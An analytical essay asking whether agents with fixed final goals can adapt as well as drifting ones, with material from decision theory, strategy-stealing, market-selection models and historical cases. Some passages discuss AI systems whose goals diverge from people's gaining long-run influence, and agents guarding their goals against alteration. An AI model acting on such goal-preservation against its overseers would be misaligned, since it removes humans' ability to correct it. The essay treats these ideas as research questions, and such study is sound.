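# Can agents with fixed final goals adapt as well as agents whose values drift?

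## What are fixed goals and value drift, and why does competition matter to them?

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something the agent wants because it serves a final goal, as most people want money for what it buys. Value drift is a change in final goals that the earlier goals gave no reason to make. It can happen within one person or institution, or down a line of descendants. Writers on the long-term future worry about value drift because they suspect that competition drives it. Over enough generations, control would pass to agents whose values happened to help them compete, and anyone who insisted on keeping their present values would lose ground. This suspicion rests partly on the assumption that an agent whose final goals never change must adapt less well than one whose final goals change with circumstances. That assumption is not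 obvious, because an agent can change a great deal without changing what it ultimately wants.

Suppose a family makes harness for farm horses in 1890. Its members want, for its own sake, their descendants to have a decent living and stay together. To that end, they value a good reputation among local farmers, mainly because it helps sales. They also rely on heuristics, simple rules that save them from working out the best action each time, such as buying hides in autumn and giving no credit to strangers. By 1930 the farmers have tractors. The grandchildren make car seats in another town, have forgotten the rule about hides, and worry about what the buyers at two car factories think of them. Nearly everything about the business has changed, but the family still has the same final goal.

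This family is a fixed-goal agent, or strictly a fixed-goal lineage, because its final goals stay the same while everything else about it may change. Its ability to change its strategies, heuristics and instrumental values is called instrumental flexibility. A drifting agent is one whose final goals change over time and which does nothing to prevent it. The usual measure for comparing their success is fitness, which here means the long-run growth rate of an agent's or lineage's share of resources or population. The family's fitness depends on whether its wealth grows faster than other people's, regardless of whether anyone in it is happy.

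Decision theory can express the same distinction compactly. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes, and its final goals as a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number. A strategy specifies what to do at every choice point, and the agent follows a strategy with the highest expected *u*. If the tree changes, the best strategy may well change even though *u* stays the same. A change in *u* is different because it can alter what the agent does without any change in the tree.

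### Three changes that look alike

A neighbour can see that the workshop has switched from making harness to making seats, but not why. The family may simply have a new strategy for earning its living. The grandchildren may also have come to value growth instrumentally, because small suppliers go under, and they may think about little else at work. Or growth may have become a final goal, which they want whether or not it does the family any good.

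The difference shows when the new aim stops serving the old one. Suppose a merger would double the business but put half the cousins out of work. A family that values growth as a means would turn it down, while one that has come to value growth for its own sake would accept. The two families may behave identically for decades before such an offer arrives, so claims about value drift in history are hard to check.

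A change of belief can also look like a change of final goals. *Convergence and compromise*, an essay on how far people's moral views might converge in future, gives the example of two people who disagree over whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Likewise, someone who switches sides on the question may have learned something while keeping the same final goals. This complicates the usual evidence for drift. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik points out that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern irreligiosity and sexual freedom, and that early Christians would probably consider much liberal Christianity heretical. Some of that difference is surely in final goals. But a peasant who wants heresy suppressed because he believes it sends his neighbours to hell, and a descendant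 who tolerates it because she does not believe in hell, could both want their neighbours to fare well. Nobody knows how much of the difference comes from goals and how much from beliefs.

Value drift includes both random changes in final goals and changes that competition favours. The term can mislead because biologists use "drift" in contrast to selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces the biological idea to the naturalist Gulick, who noticed in 1873 that snails living in very similar conditions could differ in form, so adaptation to different surroundings could not explain the differences.

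### Drift within an agent and shifts between agents

A society's values can change even if none of its members' values do. Suppose half of a country's wealth belongs to families who save hard and half to families who spend freely, and that the savers' wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the spenders' by 2 per cent. The savers will hold about 73 per cent of the wealth after a century and about 95 per cent after three. A historian who looked only at where the money went would conclude that the country had become thrifty, even though no family had changed its outlook.

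Tomasik thinks the distinction matters a lot for anyone who hopes to influence the distant future. If the competing values are fixed, one can argue that a group's present share of wealth and power is a rough guide to the share it can expect later, though wars, lucky investments and shifting coalitions will change the actual figure. If the values mutate, the present share is no guide, because a group with a large share today may leave it to heirs who want something else. The savers and spenders show that the guide can fail even with fixed values, when some values make their holders grow more slowly. Most of the disagreement is over whether values have to slow their holders' growth or do so only when the holders are careless.

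### How competition might shape values

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition between rivals takes the world somewhere that "almost no one would have chosen". The world must end up persistently and significantly different from what its dominant actors would have chosen if they could have decided beforehand. The definition covers both good and bad futures.

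Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations and tended to beat hunter-gatherers in fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. After some thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers they displaced, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have voted against the change if they could. They couldn't, because nobody could coordinate the whole species with Stone Age technology.

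The example is weaker evidence about values than it first looks. A band that took up farming to feed the same children had changed its strategy, and a band that died out had lost its share to others. Neither case requires anyone's final goals to have changed. Assadi does not claim otherwise, since the definition of an evolutionary future covers changes in what actors prefer, changes in which kind of actor dominates, and large uncompensated side effects. Farming is good evidence that competition can force people into a way of life they would rather not have. Stable values therefore protect against only part of what Assadi describes, because agents with perfectly stable goals could still have an evolutionary future in which everyone farms and few are glad to.

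Competition can also directly change what actors want. Assadi gives two speculative cases. In the first, digital minds that are easy to copy and modify might evolve to do their jobs better by becoming more focused, more committed, and happier at work or more afraid of doing it badly. Over many rounds, this could carry their goals far from anything that people at the start would have approved. In the second, a civilisation spreads through space without central control, and agents who want resources only to copy themselves and claim more space gradually outcompete the rest. Such changes are hard to undo, because if somebody later gains the power to stop the competition and choose a direction, their choice will already reflect the values that competition gave them.

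Competition may have produced the values people have now, which is one reason to take its effect on values seriously. Beren Millidge argued in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a December 2025 talk, that human values are not arbitrary and that they evolved through Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources can barely support them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the same worry about competition in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) and tried to isolate its hardest version, in which good values have an inherent disadvantage that their holders cannot overcome.

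Modern life offers some evidence on the other side, since Assadi notes that many practices that look like competitive handicaps are widespread and durable. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Political constitutions and features of world religions persist for centuries without any obvious competitive edge. Assadi gives two reasons why competitive pressure may be weak only temporarily. Wealth per person is far above subsistence today, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually bring people back down to subsistence. Technology also changes so fast now that selection has little time to spread the habits that suit each level of technology, and it would have more time if change slowed.

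Assadi finds it hard to see what could prevent an evolutionary future except a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or weapons and defences that favour the defender so much that each community could ignore its rivals. Each of these would restrain competition or shelter people from it. If agents with fixed goals can adapt as well as other agents, then values, at least, can be protected without restraining anyone.

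The economist Robin Hanson doubted in 2018 that protecting values inside an agent would be enough. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson allows that people might build competitive AI systems whose values sit in small modules, stored redundantly and insulated from changes elsewhere in the system. Such systems might suffer much less than humans do from internal and cultural drift, but Hanson still expects their values to drift "due to influence drift and competition". Influence drift is a shift in who holds power, as happened with the savers and spenders, and protecting each agent's goals does not prevent it.

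Hanson seems right that luck will shift influence among agents however well each one guards its goals. But competition shifts influence in a consistent direction only if some final goals make agents less fit than other goals do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has replied that an agent can often copy a successful rival's strategy without adopting the rival's values.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

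In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the usual argument for expecting agents to guard their final goals. Tomasik quotes his central example, in which an arsonist could alter a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent's future self would then stop collecting books and start destroying them. Because the agent loves books now, it rates that prospect as terrible and will go to great lengths to prevent the alteration.

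The reasoning applies to any goals, not just those about books. Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and *v* the proposed replacement. When the agent later faces a set of options, it will choose the best option by *u* if it keeps *u*, and the best by *v* if it switches. The first choice scores at least as high by *u* as the second, because no available option scores higher by *u*. An agent that now has *u* must judge the switch by *u*, so it cannot expect to gain from switching.

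The argument assumes that the switch affects the world only through the agent's later choices. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) lists three exceptions, which all arise because a utility function is physically stored somewhere. An agent might have the peculiar goal of having a different utility function. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent does better by deleting parts it expects never to use. Or the agent might give itself a real desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, so that they believe its threats. Omohundro considers the first two unlikely to matter and finds the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting.

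Some philosophers reject the conclusion altogether. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In one of their examples, which a critic simplified for an online discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on the first day but does not press the button, so on the second day she no longer has the goal and does not paint. There seems to be no moment at which she neglects the means to a goal she has. The critic replied that there is such a moment, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall blue then, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting it painted.

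Another participant in that discussion put the difference in symbols. An agent might try to maximise the sum over time of V₀(sₜ), where V₀ stands for its current values and sₜ for the state of the world at time *t*. Such an agent protects its goals. Or it might maximise the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), judging each moment by the values it has at that moment. It would then want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. The book-lover is plainly the first kind of agent, and so are most people when they think about what they care about most. The critic's reply looks stronger for agents of that kind. Southan and colleagues may still be right that instrumental rationality alone does not require every agent to be like this. Their point affects how many fixed-goal agents we should expect, but leaves open how well those agents would compete.

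An agent may want to keep its goal and still fail to. Tomasik observes that people already try, with marriage vows and corporate mission statements, and that human societies have drifted anyway. Assadi gives several reasons why artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than humans, might change this. Digital error correction could preserve a very detailed record of values indefinitely. AI systems need not age or die, so they need not be replaced by a new generation with its own ideas. And if a system's goals did drift, its operators might be able to reset it to an earlier state. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes a longer case for this view, arguing that institutions built on such systems could faithfully pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years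 and perhaps trillions. It mainly argues that this would be feasible, and says much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

Tomasik leans towards thinking that keeping goals unchanged is pretty hard. A system that improves itself a billion times has a billion chances to damage its goals by accident. If each revision carried an independent risk of one in a million, the goals would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first million revisions and practically no chance of surviving all billion. Computers are also easier to edit than brains, so advanced AI could speed up drift without vigorous efforts to preserve goals.

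Even if the optimists are right that an agent can keep its final goals for as long as it likes, doing so may put it at a disadvantage. The harness makers' grandchildren had to notice that tractors were coming, work out what the family's purpose required in a world without farm horses, and check that the car-seat business still served it. A rival firm whose owners came to love whatever was selling would have skipped some of that work. A fixed-goal agent's overhead is the fitness it gives up by working out, checking and revising its strategies in light of its goals. If the overhead is close to zero, competition does not select on final goals as such. If it is large and permanent, even a small yearly difference will do to the fixed-goal agent what it did to the spenders.

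## How could an agent with fixed goals match any rival's strategy?

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, imagined one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the first spent her resources on happiness at once, the second would spread unchecked. She would do better to gather resources about as fast as he does, or join with others to stop him, and make people happy later. Almost anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever they want from it, has similar reason to survive, acquire resources and defend their descendants. If they all do so, they will behave alike for a long time, and their different final goals will give none of them an advantage.

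An agent may lose very little by postponing its final goals. For example, settlers spreading into empty territory could carry a written instruction about what to do once nothing is left to claim. The instruction would hardly slow them down compared with their tools, food and weapons.

Christiano makes an exception for patience, which is partly a matter of values. Patient investors earn higher returns and end up with more of the wealth. People who care what their government looks like in a century will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs up on this year's fights. So if selection works efficiently, the people today with the most influence over the world in a thousand years will be those who care what happens then. Christiano therefore claims only that among agents who care equally about the far future, their other values make no difference to who wins.

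### The argument in steps

Suppose a fixed-goal agent faces a rival with a very fit strategy. The agent can keep up if five things are true:

1. It cares about the long run enough to choose growth over present enjoyment.
2. It can recognise that the rival's strategy is fitter than its own.
3. It can carry that strategy out, and the strategy works as well for it as for the rival.
4. Its final goal does not forbid the strategy.
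5. Its overhead is small.

Let *g*ᵣ be the rival's long-run growth rate, *g*ₓ the fixed-goal agent's, and *c* the overhead, all per generation. If the agent can recognise, carry out and accept the rival's strategy, then it can grow at *g*ᵣ before overhead. Since it cares about the long run, it will pass up that strategy only for one that is at least as fit. So

*g*ₓ ≥ *g*ᵣ − *c*.

The agent's final goal does not appear in the inequality and matters only through the five conditions, each of which can fail. The harness makers of 1890 might not have foreseen tractors, or might have foreseen them but had no money for new machines. They might also have sworn never to work for a factory, and that goal would have ruled out the fitter strategy. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai also suggested that any stable, far-sighted agent people can build in time may be too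 inefficient to survive. In the inequality, this would mean that *c* is large.

### What a small overhead does over time

Suppose a fixed-goal lineage and a drifting lineage start with equal resources, and that overhead makes the fixed-goal lineage grow by 0.1 percentage points less per generation. After *n* generations, its share of the total is about 1/(1 + e^(0.001*n*)). That is 27 per cent after 1,000 generations, just under 5 per cent after 3,000, and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000. For human families with 25-year generations, 1,000 generations is 25,000 years, which is too slow to be a practical concern. But a firm that lost as much at every monthly review would fall to the same 27 per cent share in 83 years.

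This assumes that drift does not slow growth, which favours the drifting lineage. Its later generations may come to want leisure or martyrdom and give up whatever made their ancestors rich. If such changes lower its average growth per generation by *d*, the fixed-goal lineage grows faster whenever *d* is greater than *c*. With *d* at 0.3 percentage points and *c* at 0.1, the fixed-goal lineage would hold 88 per cent after 1,000 generations. Both numbers are hard to measure, and the argument so far gives no reason to expect either to be larger.

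It also matters a lot whether the overhead recurs. An agent might use a lot of resources to work out its strategy once and very few afterwards. If it starts with half of all resources, loses 1 per cent in the first generation, and its loss halves in each generation after that, its total loss never reaches 2 per cent and it permanently keeps more than 49 per cent of the resources.

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) showed that an investor in a repeated asset market survives if and only if its regret stays within some fixed amount of every competitor's. Regret is how far an investor's accumulated growth falls short of what the best single investment rule would have earned in hindsight. Computer scientists usually count a learning method as a success if its average regret per period goes to zero. An investor whose regret grows very slowly, with the logarithm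 of time, meets that standard, but its share of wealth still shrinks toward zero if some competitor's regret stays bounded.

So a fixed-goal agent that wants to last for ever needs an overhead with a finite total. But an overhead with an infinite total can take a very long time to matter. Suppose the overhead is 1 per cent in the first generation, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The total grows without limit, so the agent's share eventually shrinks towards zero. Yet its share is still 48 per cent after 1,000 generations, and the number of generations it takes to fall to 1 per cent is about 200 digits long.

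Competition may also end. Suppose two groups are racing for unclaimed territory and one is very slightly slower. The faster group gets nearly everything only if the territory is infinite. When the territory is finite, the slower group loses only a small share, and it can then pursue its final goals, provided it can defend what it has. If rivals can still attack, competition continues and the overhead keeps compounding.

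### Strategy stealing

The inequality depends on the strategy working as well for the fixed-goal agent as for its rival. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) names a general version of this condition, in the context of AI systems whose goals differ from people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can later use it for any purpose, as is usually true of money.

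The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about board games in which having an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a sure way to win. The first player could make any move, then use that method as if moving second. They can't both win, so the second player has no such method.

Wei Dai noted in the discussion under Christiano's post that the word "assumption" reflects the idea's role in an argument by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor's argument concerns games in which any number of players divide a fixed total. Each player chooses an action, and each player's share depends on those actions and possibly on a fact nobody knows in advance. The rules are the same for every player, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares.

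Suppose 90 of 100 players want one thing and the other 10 want another. The 90 can split into nine teams of ten, and each team can choose its actions by the same method as the ten rivals, making its own random draws if the method involves chance. Because the rules treat all ten teams alike and they use the same method, each team, including the rivals, expects a tenth of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The 90 need to know what the rivals' method is, but not why it works.

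This result protects the large majority, but a minority can still lose almost everything, even in a perfectly symmetric game. Suppose every player submits a password, and only those who gave the most popular one share the prize. If the majority secretly agrees on one of a million passwords, an outsider knows that the winning strategy is to give the majority's password but has only a one-in-a-million chance of matching it. A fixed-goal lineage could be in the same position if its rivals coordinate against it, however well it can imitate any one of them.

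Even a majority may do worse than expected for its size. Suppose five people each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the other colour split the money. Two of the five work together, one choosing red and the other blue. If the other three all choose the same colour, they lose three dollars between them. If they split two and one, they lose fifty cents between them. The three lose either way because they can't divide evenly into teams of two that copy the pair's strategy.

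The fixed total matters because it makes one side's loss the other side's gain. Without a fixed total, a party can gain by threatening to destroy things. Suppose two villages share a well, and one would rather poison it than share. The other village can make the same threat, but it doesn't want to carry it out, and the first village may know that. Although both villages have the same options, the difference in their values affects who gets the water.

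Strategies also need adapting before anyone can copy them. If a rival grew rich by building a port on its coast, an agent copies the strategy by exploiting whatever its own land is good for, and working that out may take as much skill as thinking of the port did. Wei Dai argued that people would often fail at this against a more capable AI, because they could not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano described the assumption as something to adopt for the sake of argument, and added that it could also fail if people handed their resources to an AI system that did not share their goals, because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time. This worried him more than the chance that people would opt out of competing.

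Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about how much a difference in patience would matter. Christiano suggested that if AI systems cared more than people do about the long run, they might gain a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. Both can be right, since an agent that loses 90 per cent of its resources once and then keeps pace with its rivals for ever survives but achieves its goals poorly.

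### Which investors survive

Economists have studied a cleaner case of competition between agents with different preferences. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked whether markets move wealth towards people with more accurate beliefs. They found that if markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event, survival depends only on traders' beliefs and discount factors, and not on their attitudes to risk. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience, so someone with a factor of 0.98 values a benefit next year at 98 per cent of the same benefit now.

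Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, set out the result as a formula for the case where the same odds apply in every period. Trader *i*'s survival index is

*s*ᵢ = log βᵢ − *I*ᵢ,

where βᵢ is the discount factor and *I*ᵢ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If event *k* has true probability *p*ₖ and the trader thinks it is *q*ₖ, then *I* is the sum over all events of *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ). It is zero when the beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes, in the sense that their consumption goes to zero.

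If a trader thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, her mistake gives an *I* of about 0.020. With a discount factor of 0.99, her index is about −0.030. A trader with correct beliefs will outlast her if his discount factor is 0.98, which gives him an index of −0.020, but she will outlast him if it is 0.96, which gives him −0.041.

Traders' risk attitudes, which are reflected in the shape of their utility functions, affect how fast the losing trader's consumption shrinks towards zero, but not whether it does. Marginal utility is how much a trader would value a little more consumption. In an efficient allocation, the ratio of the loser's marginal utility to the winner's grows roughly like e^(*t*Δ), where *t* is time and Δ is the difference between their indices. Total consumption has a ceiling, so the winner's marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The ratio can therefore grow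 without limit only if the loser's marginal utility does too, which requires the loser's consumption to shrink towards zero.

This supports Christiano fairly directly. The model has one consumption good and doesn't specify what traders use it for, so two equally patient and accurate traders do equally well even if one spends it all on hymn books and the other on racehorses.

But the theorem needs quite strong conditions. Besides complete markets and a ceiling on total consumption, it needs traders who discount the future at a constant rate, maximise expected utility and would give almost anything to avoid consuming nothing at all. Several economists have since relaxed the ceiling, and preferences come back in. If total consumption grows at rate *g*, Blume and Easley show that for a common family of utility functions the index becomes

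*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)*g*,

where γ is the number usually called relative risk aversion. In an economy growing at 2 per cent, a trader with a γ of 3 has an index 0.04 lower than an otherwise identical trader with a γ of 1, and in the long run the first trader's share of consumption shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a period. Blume and Easley point out that this would happen even in a world with no risk. A high γ means that extra consumption soon loses its appeal, so a trader who expects to be richer later has less reason to save now.

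Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly and persistently mistaken beliefs dominate the market. When everyone has the same preferences, mistaken investors do vanish in the long run, but Yan's calibrations suggest that this takes an extremely long time. In *Market Selection* (2009), Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that when traders differ only in their beliefs, those with accurate beliefs win if either total consumption or relative risk aversion is bounded, but may not otherwise. According to *Market selection in large economies* (2019), the shape of preferences can matter even when total consumption is bounded if there are enough traders, because a tiny trader's consumption can still grow without limit relative to its starting point.

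The assumption of constant discounting and expected utility also matters. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) reports a result by Borovička that an investor with less accurate forecasts can dominate if everyone's preferences treat risk and delay separately. Majumdar's own model keeps the standard preferences and lets forecast errors change over time. The less accurate investor's share goes to zero exactly when the running total of squared errors grows without bound. Because the errors are squared, a spell of optimism does not make up for a spell of pessimism. As with overhead, an agent can keep making mistakes forever without its share going to zero if the mistakes shrink fast enough.

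When markets are incomplete, a trader with correct beliefs can end up with a smaller share of wealth than one with wrong beliefs. Blume and Easley describe two traders who save by buying the same asset. One correctly expects it to double his money, the other wrongly expects it to triple hers, and no security lets him bet against her. Her optimism makes her save more than he does, so his share of their joint wealth falls from half to less than 2 per cent in ten periods. He has made no mistake by his own standards, because he prefers to consume more now given what the asset really pays.

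He also isn't trying to maintain his share of wealth. Traders in these models want to maximize discounted consumption, and they will let their share shrink if that is the best plan. Someone who cared about their long-run share would copy the optimist's saving without her false belief. The survey's rule for doing this is to save at least as large a fraction of one's wealth as anyone else does and spread it across the possible events according to their true probabilities. So these exceptions weaken the argument for fixed-goal agents less than they weaken the claim that only patience and accuracy matter. For that claim to hold, "patience" has to cover everything that affects how much an agent saves, including how quickly extra consumption loses value to it as it consumes more.

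Following the rule requires knowing the true probabilities, which may be the harder part. Easley and colleagues compared two kinds of learner. A Bayesian starts with a set of possible models of the world and shifts weight towards those that predict well, while a no-regret learner is more cautious and assumes nothing about how the world works. The Bayesian drives out the no-regret learners if its set includes the true model, but vanishes instead if the true model is missing, even when another model in the set is very close to it. A Bayesian can also do badly after the world changes, because it has nearly ruled out the model that is now correct. Easley and colleagues' remedy is to stop the weight on any model from falling too near zero, so that it can recover later. An agent can do this without changing its goals.

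### Why history looks different

Few patient dynasties or movements in history have kept their purposes and done as well as anyone else, though we might expect many if this argument is right. Christiano offers two explanations.

Animals, including people, mostly don't plan backwards from distant outcomes. Their large-scale goals emerge from short-range drives and habits. A rabbit, for example, breeds without planning for future generations. A creature that doesn't plan will expand only if its drives lead to expansion, so selection favours those drives. Christiano sees something similar in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while others find it hard to decide to grow as a means to something else without compromising their values.

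People also copy their values badly. A parent who wants her children to share her ideals gets, in his phrase, "very lossy copies". A foundation can spread its influence only by hiring, and new staff bring the values of the population they come from, so over the years the foundation's values drift back towards that population's. Selection can act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next. A habit of planning for the far future, or a set of ideals that calls for it, may not be passed on reliably enough for selection to make it much more common.

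Christiano expects both obstacles to weaken if people build organisations or machines that can expand because expansion is useful, and that can decide what their successors value. He conceded to Wei Dai that values might change in important ways before then, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance of handling that successfully at above 50 per cent but below 90.

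The explanations are plausible, but they make the argument hard to test. Almost every lineage on record planned badly or copied its values badly, so almost none was a true fixed-goal agent. These lineages' failure to keep their values is not evidence that such an agent would lose, but there is also no record of one winning.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, criticises Christiano's use of the argument. Christiano was optimistic because he thought people's long-term wishes are mostly altruistic and fairly close to his own. Crawford replies that Nazis, Maoists and religious fanatics also care strongly about the future. In one of his simulations, far-sighted people with values like Christiano's start as 1 per cent of the population, and fanatics whose growth rate is a fifth higher start as 0.2 per cent. The first group rises to just over 20 per cent, then declines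 as the fanatics take over. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and thinks nobody has a principled way to estimate the real ones.

That is a fair objection to the optimism, but it doesn't refute the claim about stable values. If competition doesn't favour one far-sighted goal over another, a fanatic's fixed goals should last as well as a humanitarian's.

Crawford has a deeper doubt about patience, which is that people who care about the whole future may hesitate where someone with only short-term aims would reshape an institution for his own benefit. They have more to lose from a mistake, and he thinks they are also more aware of how little they know about the consequences of drastic action and about which values they would endorse on reflection. Hesitating does them little harm as long as they can keep saving, but it could do them great harm if a less scrupulous rival can seize something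 permanent in the meantime.

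## Which final goals leave an agent free to adapt?

Someone who wants people everywhere to be happy can farm, trade, teach or lend money, because almost any occupation might serve that goal. Someone who wants, for its own sake, to farm the valley where his grandfather is buried can change his crops and tools if the soil fails, but he can't leave. Both people have fixed goals, but only the first can copy most of what a successful rival does.

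So the inequality *g*ₓ ≥ *g*ᵣ − *c* holds only for an agent whose goal permits the rival's strategy. Any other agent has to fall back on the best strategy its goal does permit. If that strategy grows more slowly than the rival's by *k* per generation, then

*g*ₓ ≥ *g*ᵣ − *k* − *c*.

The size of *k* depends on circumstances as well as on the goal. A harness maker who vowed never to own a motor vehicle was at no disadvantage in 1890 but probably at a serious one in 1930.

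### Goals that get in the way

Some final goals can be completed. Once a society that exists only to build a cathedral has finished it, every outcome still open to the society has the same utility, so it has no reason to prefer one strategy to another or to keep competing. It must either dissolve or take up a new goal that the old one gave it no reason to adopt. If the society instead wants the cathedral to stand for ever, it always has a reason to raise money, study how stone decays and stay on good terms with whoever runs the town.

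Real organisations often do neither. In a passage reprinted in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, the management writer Peter Drucker observed that public-service institutions tend to treat their mission as a moral absolute, and that the closer they come to achieving it, the harder they work at what they are already doing.

An agent whose final goal is tied to a place or a way of life has to choose between that goal and greater wealth whenever economic growth moves elsewhere. A farmer who wants to live in his valley can stay and grow poorer relative to everyone who left, or he can leave and give up what he wanted the money for. He would be much freer if his final goal were to live in the countryside near his relatives, since they might move too.

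An agent whose goal ends at a fixed date becomes impatient as the date approaches. Suppose a trust cares only about what happens before 2050. In 2040 it will reject an investment that pays nothing for twenty years and then triples (about 5.6 per cent a year) and choose one that pays 3 per cent straight away. After 2050 the trust's discount factor is in effect zero. Blume and Easley's survival index includes the logarithm of that factor, so the trust's index is minus infinity.

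Dated targets don't cause this harm if they serve a final goal that has no end date. In 2003 the March of Dimes, an American health charity, began a campaign to cut the rate of premature births by at least 15 per cent by 2010. The rate kept rising, so the charity extended the campaign to 2020. If its final goal had covered only births before 2010, it would have had no reason to continue.

Finally, a goal may forbid certain means. Two branches of a decision tree can end with the same wealth but have different utilities if one of them involves a lie. An agent that refuses to lie gives up the difference between what lying would have earned and what the best honest alternative earns. A ban reduces an agent's flexibility only if the agent holds the ban for its own sake. If the agent is honest only to keep customers, it can drop honesty when they stop caring about it.

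### A charity that finished its job

The March of Dimes is a good example of an organization that completed its goal. Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to lead the fight against polio. Columbia University researcher David Sills studied its volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. By then, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the charity had to ask what would happen to its volunteers' energy and devotion once they had done the job.

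Baghdady and Maddock (2008) reconstructed the charity's answer from its archives in *Marching to a Different Mission*. Its president, Basil O'Connor, foresaw the problem in 1951, when Jonas Salk, a scientist the charity funded, began developing a vaccine. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors and said "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He hired a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to think about the charity's future. Glasser had Gallup survey 2,000 members of the public and had Columbia interview another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders. He also drew up 28 criteria for a new mission.

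The charity had excellent means and was looking for a new goal to suit them. The new problem had to threaten people in every region and class, so that the charity could go on collecting small gifts from millions of people. O'Connor doubted that the problems of old age would interest the local chapters. Mental illness looked unpromising partly because nobody knew what volunteers could usefully do about it.

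In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the charity would become a "flexible force" in health, starting with arthritis and birth defects alongside polio. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients, and more volunteers had left than expected. Donations had begun to fall soon after the vaccine's success in 1955, so the new mission can't have caused the whole decline, but it didn't stop it either. Donations first rose again in 1965, after the charity had dropped arthritis and settled on birth defects, and did not get back to their 1954 level until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation.

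Whether this was value drift depends on what the people involved wanted. O'Connor thought that closing the organisation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people", which suggests that he saw fighting polio as one way to serve some wider end. If so, he changed his strategy but kept his goal. Many donors seem to have wanted an end to polio, got it, and stopped giving. If the charity itself had any final goal in 1938, it was the donors' goal, so the 1958 mission was a new one.

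The March of Dimes case is fairly good evidence that an agent has nothing left to adapt for once it completes its final goal. It is much weaker evidence about whether taking a new goal is a good way to survive. The March of Dimes nearly failed at this after five years of careful planning, and we know the story in such detail because it survived and kept an archive. Charities that closed when they had finished, or that changed their mission and then failed, are much harder to study.

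The charity's example also suggests that broader goals aren't always fitter. The "flexible force" ruled out almost nothing, and the charity's supporters found it too abstract to care about. An agent that depends on other people's money may need a goal those people can picture.

### Farmers who opened workshops

The Amish, a Christian group in rural North America who travel by horse and buggy, have a goal that forbids many means. For most of the twentieth century, nearly all of them farmed. Kraybill, Nolt and Wesner (2010) estimated in *Amish enterprise* that by 2009 over half of Amish households earned their main income outside farming, mostly through small Amish firms. Elizabethtown College, which has a centre for studying the Amish, reports that fewer than 10 per cent of households in some communities now live mainly from farming, and calls the move away from farming the biggest change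 in Amish society in a century.

Most Amish gave up farming because horse-powered farms could not compete with mechanised ones and young families could not afford land. Farming had looked like the heart of their way of life, and they still revere it, but they stayed in the church after they stopped farming. That suggests they had valued farming mainly as a means of staying close to their families and apart from the world. They could also return to it. When Indiana's recreational-vehicle factories laid off Amish workers, some of them grew strawberries and tomatoes under hoops and sold vegetables at an auction they had set up themselves, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indiana's Amish, laid off from RV factories, return to their plows*.

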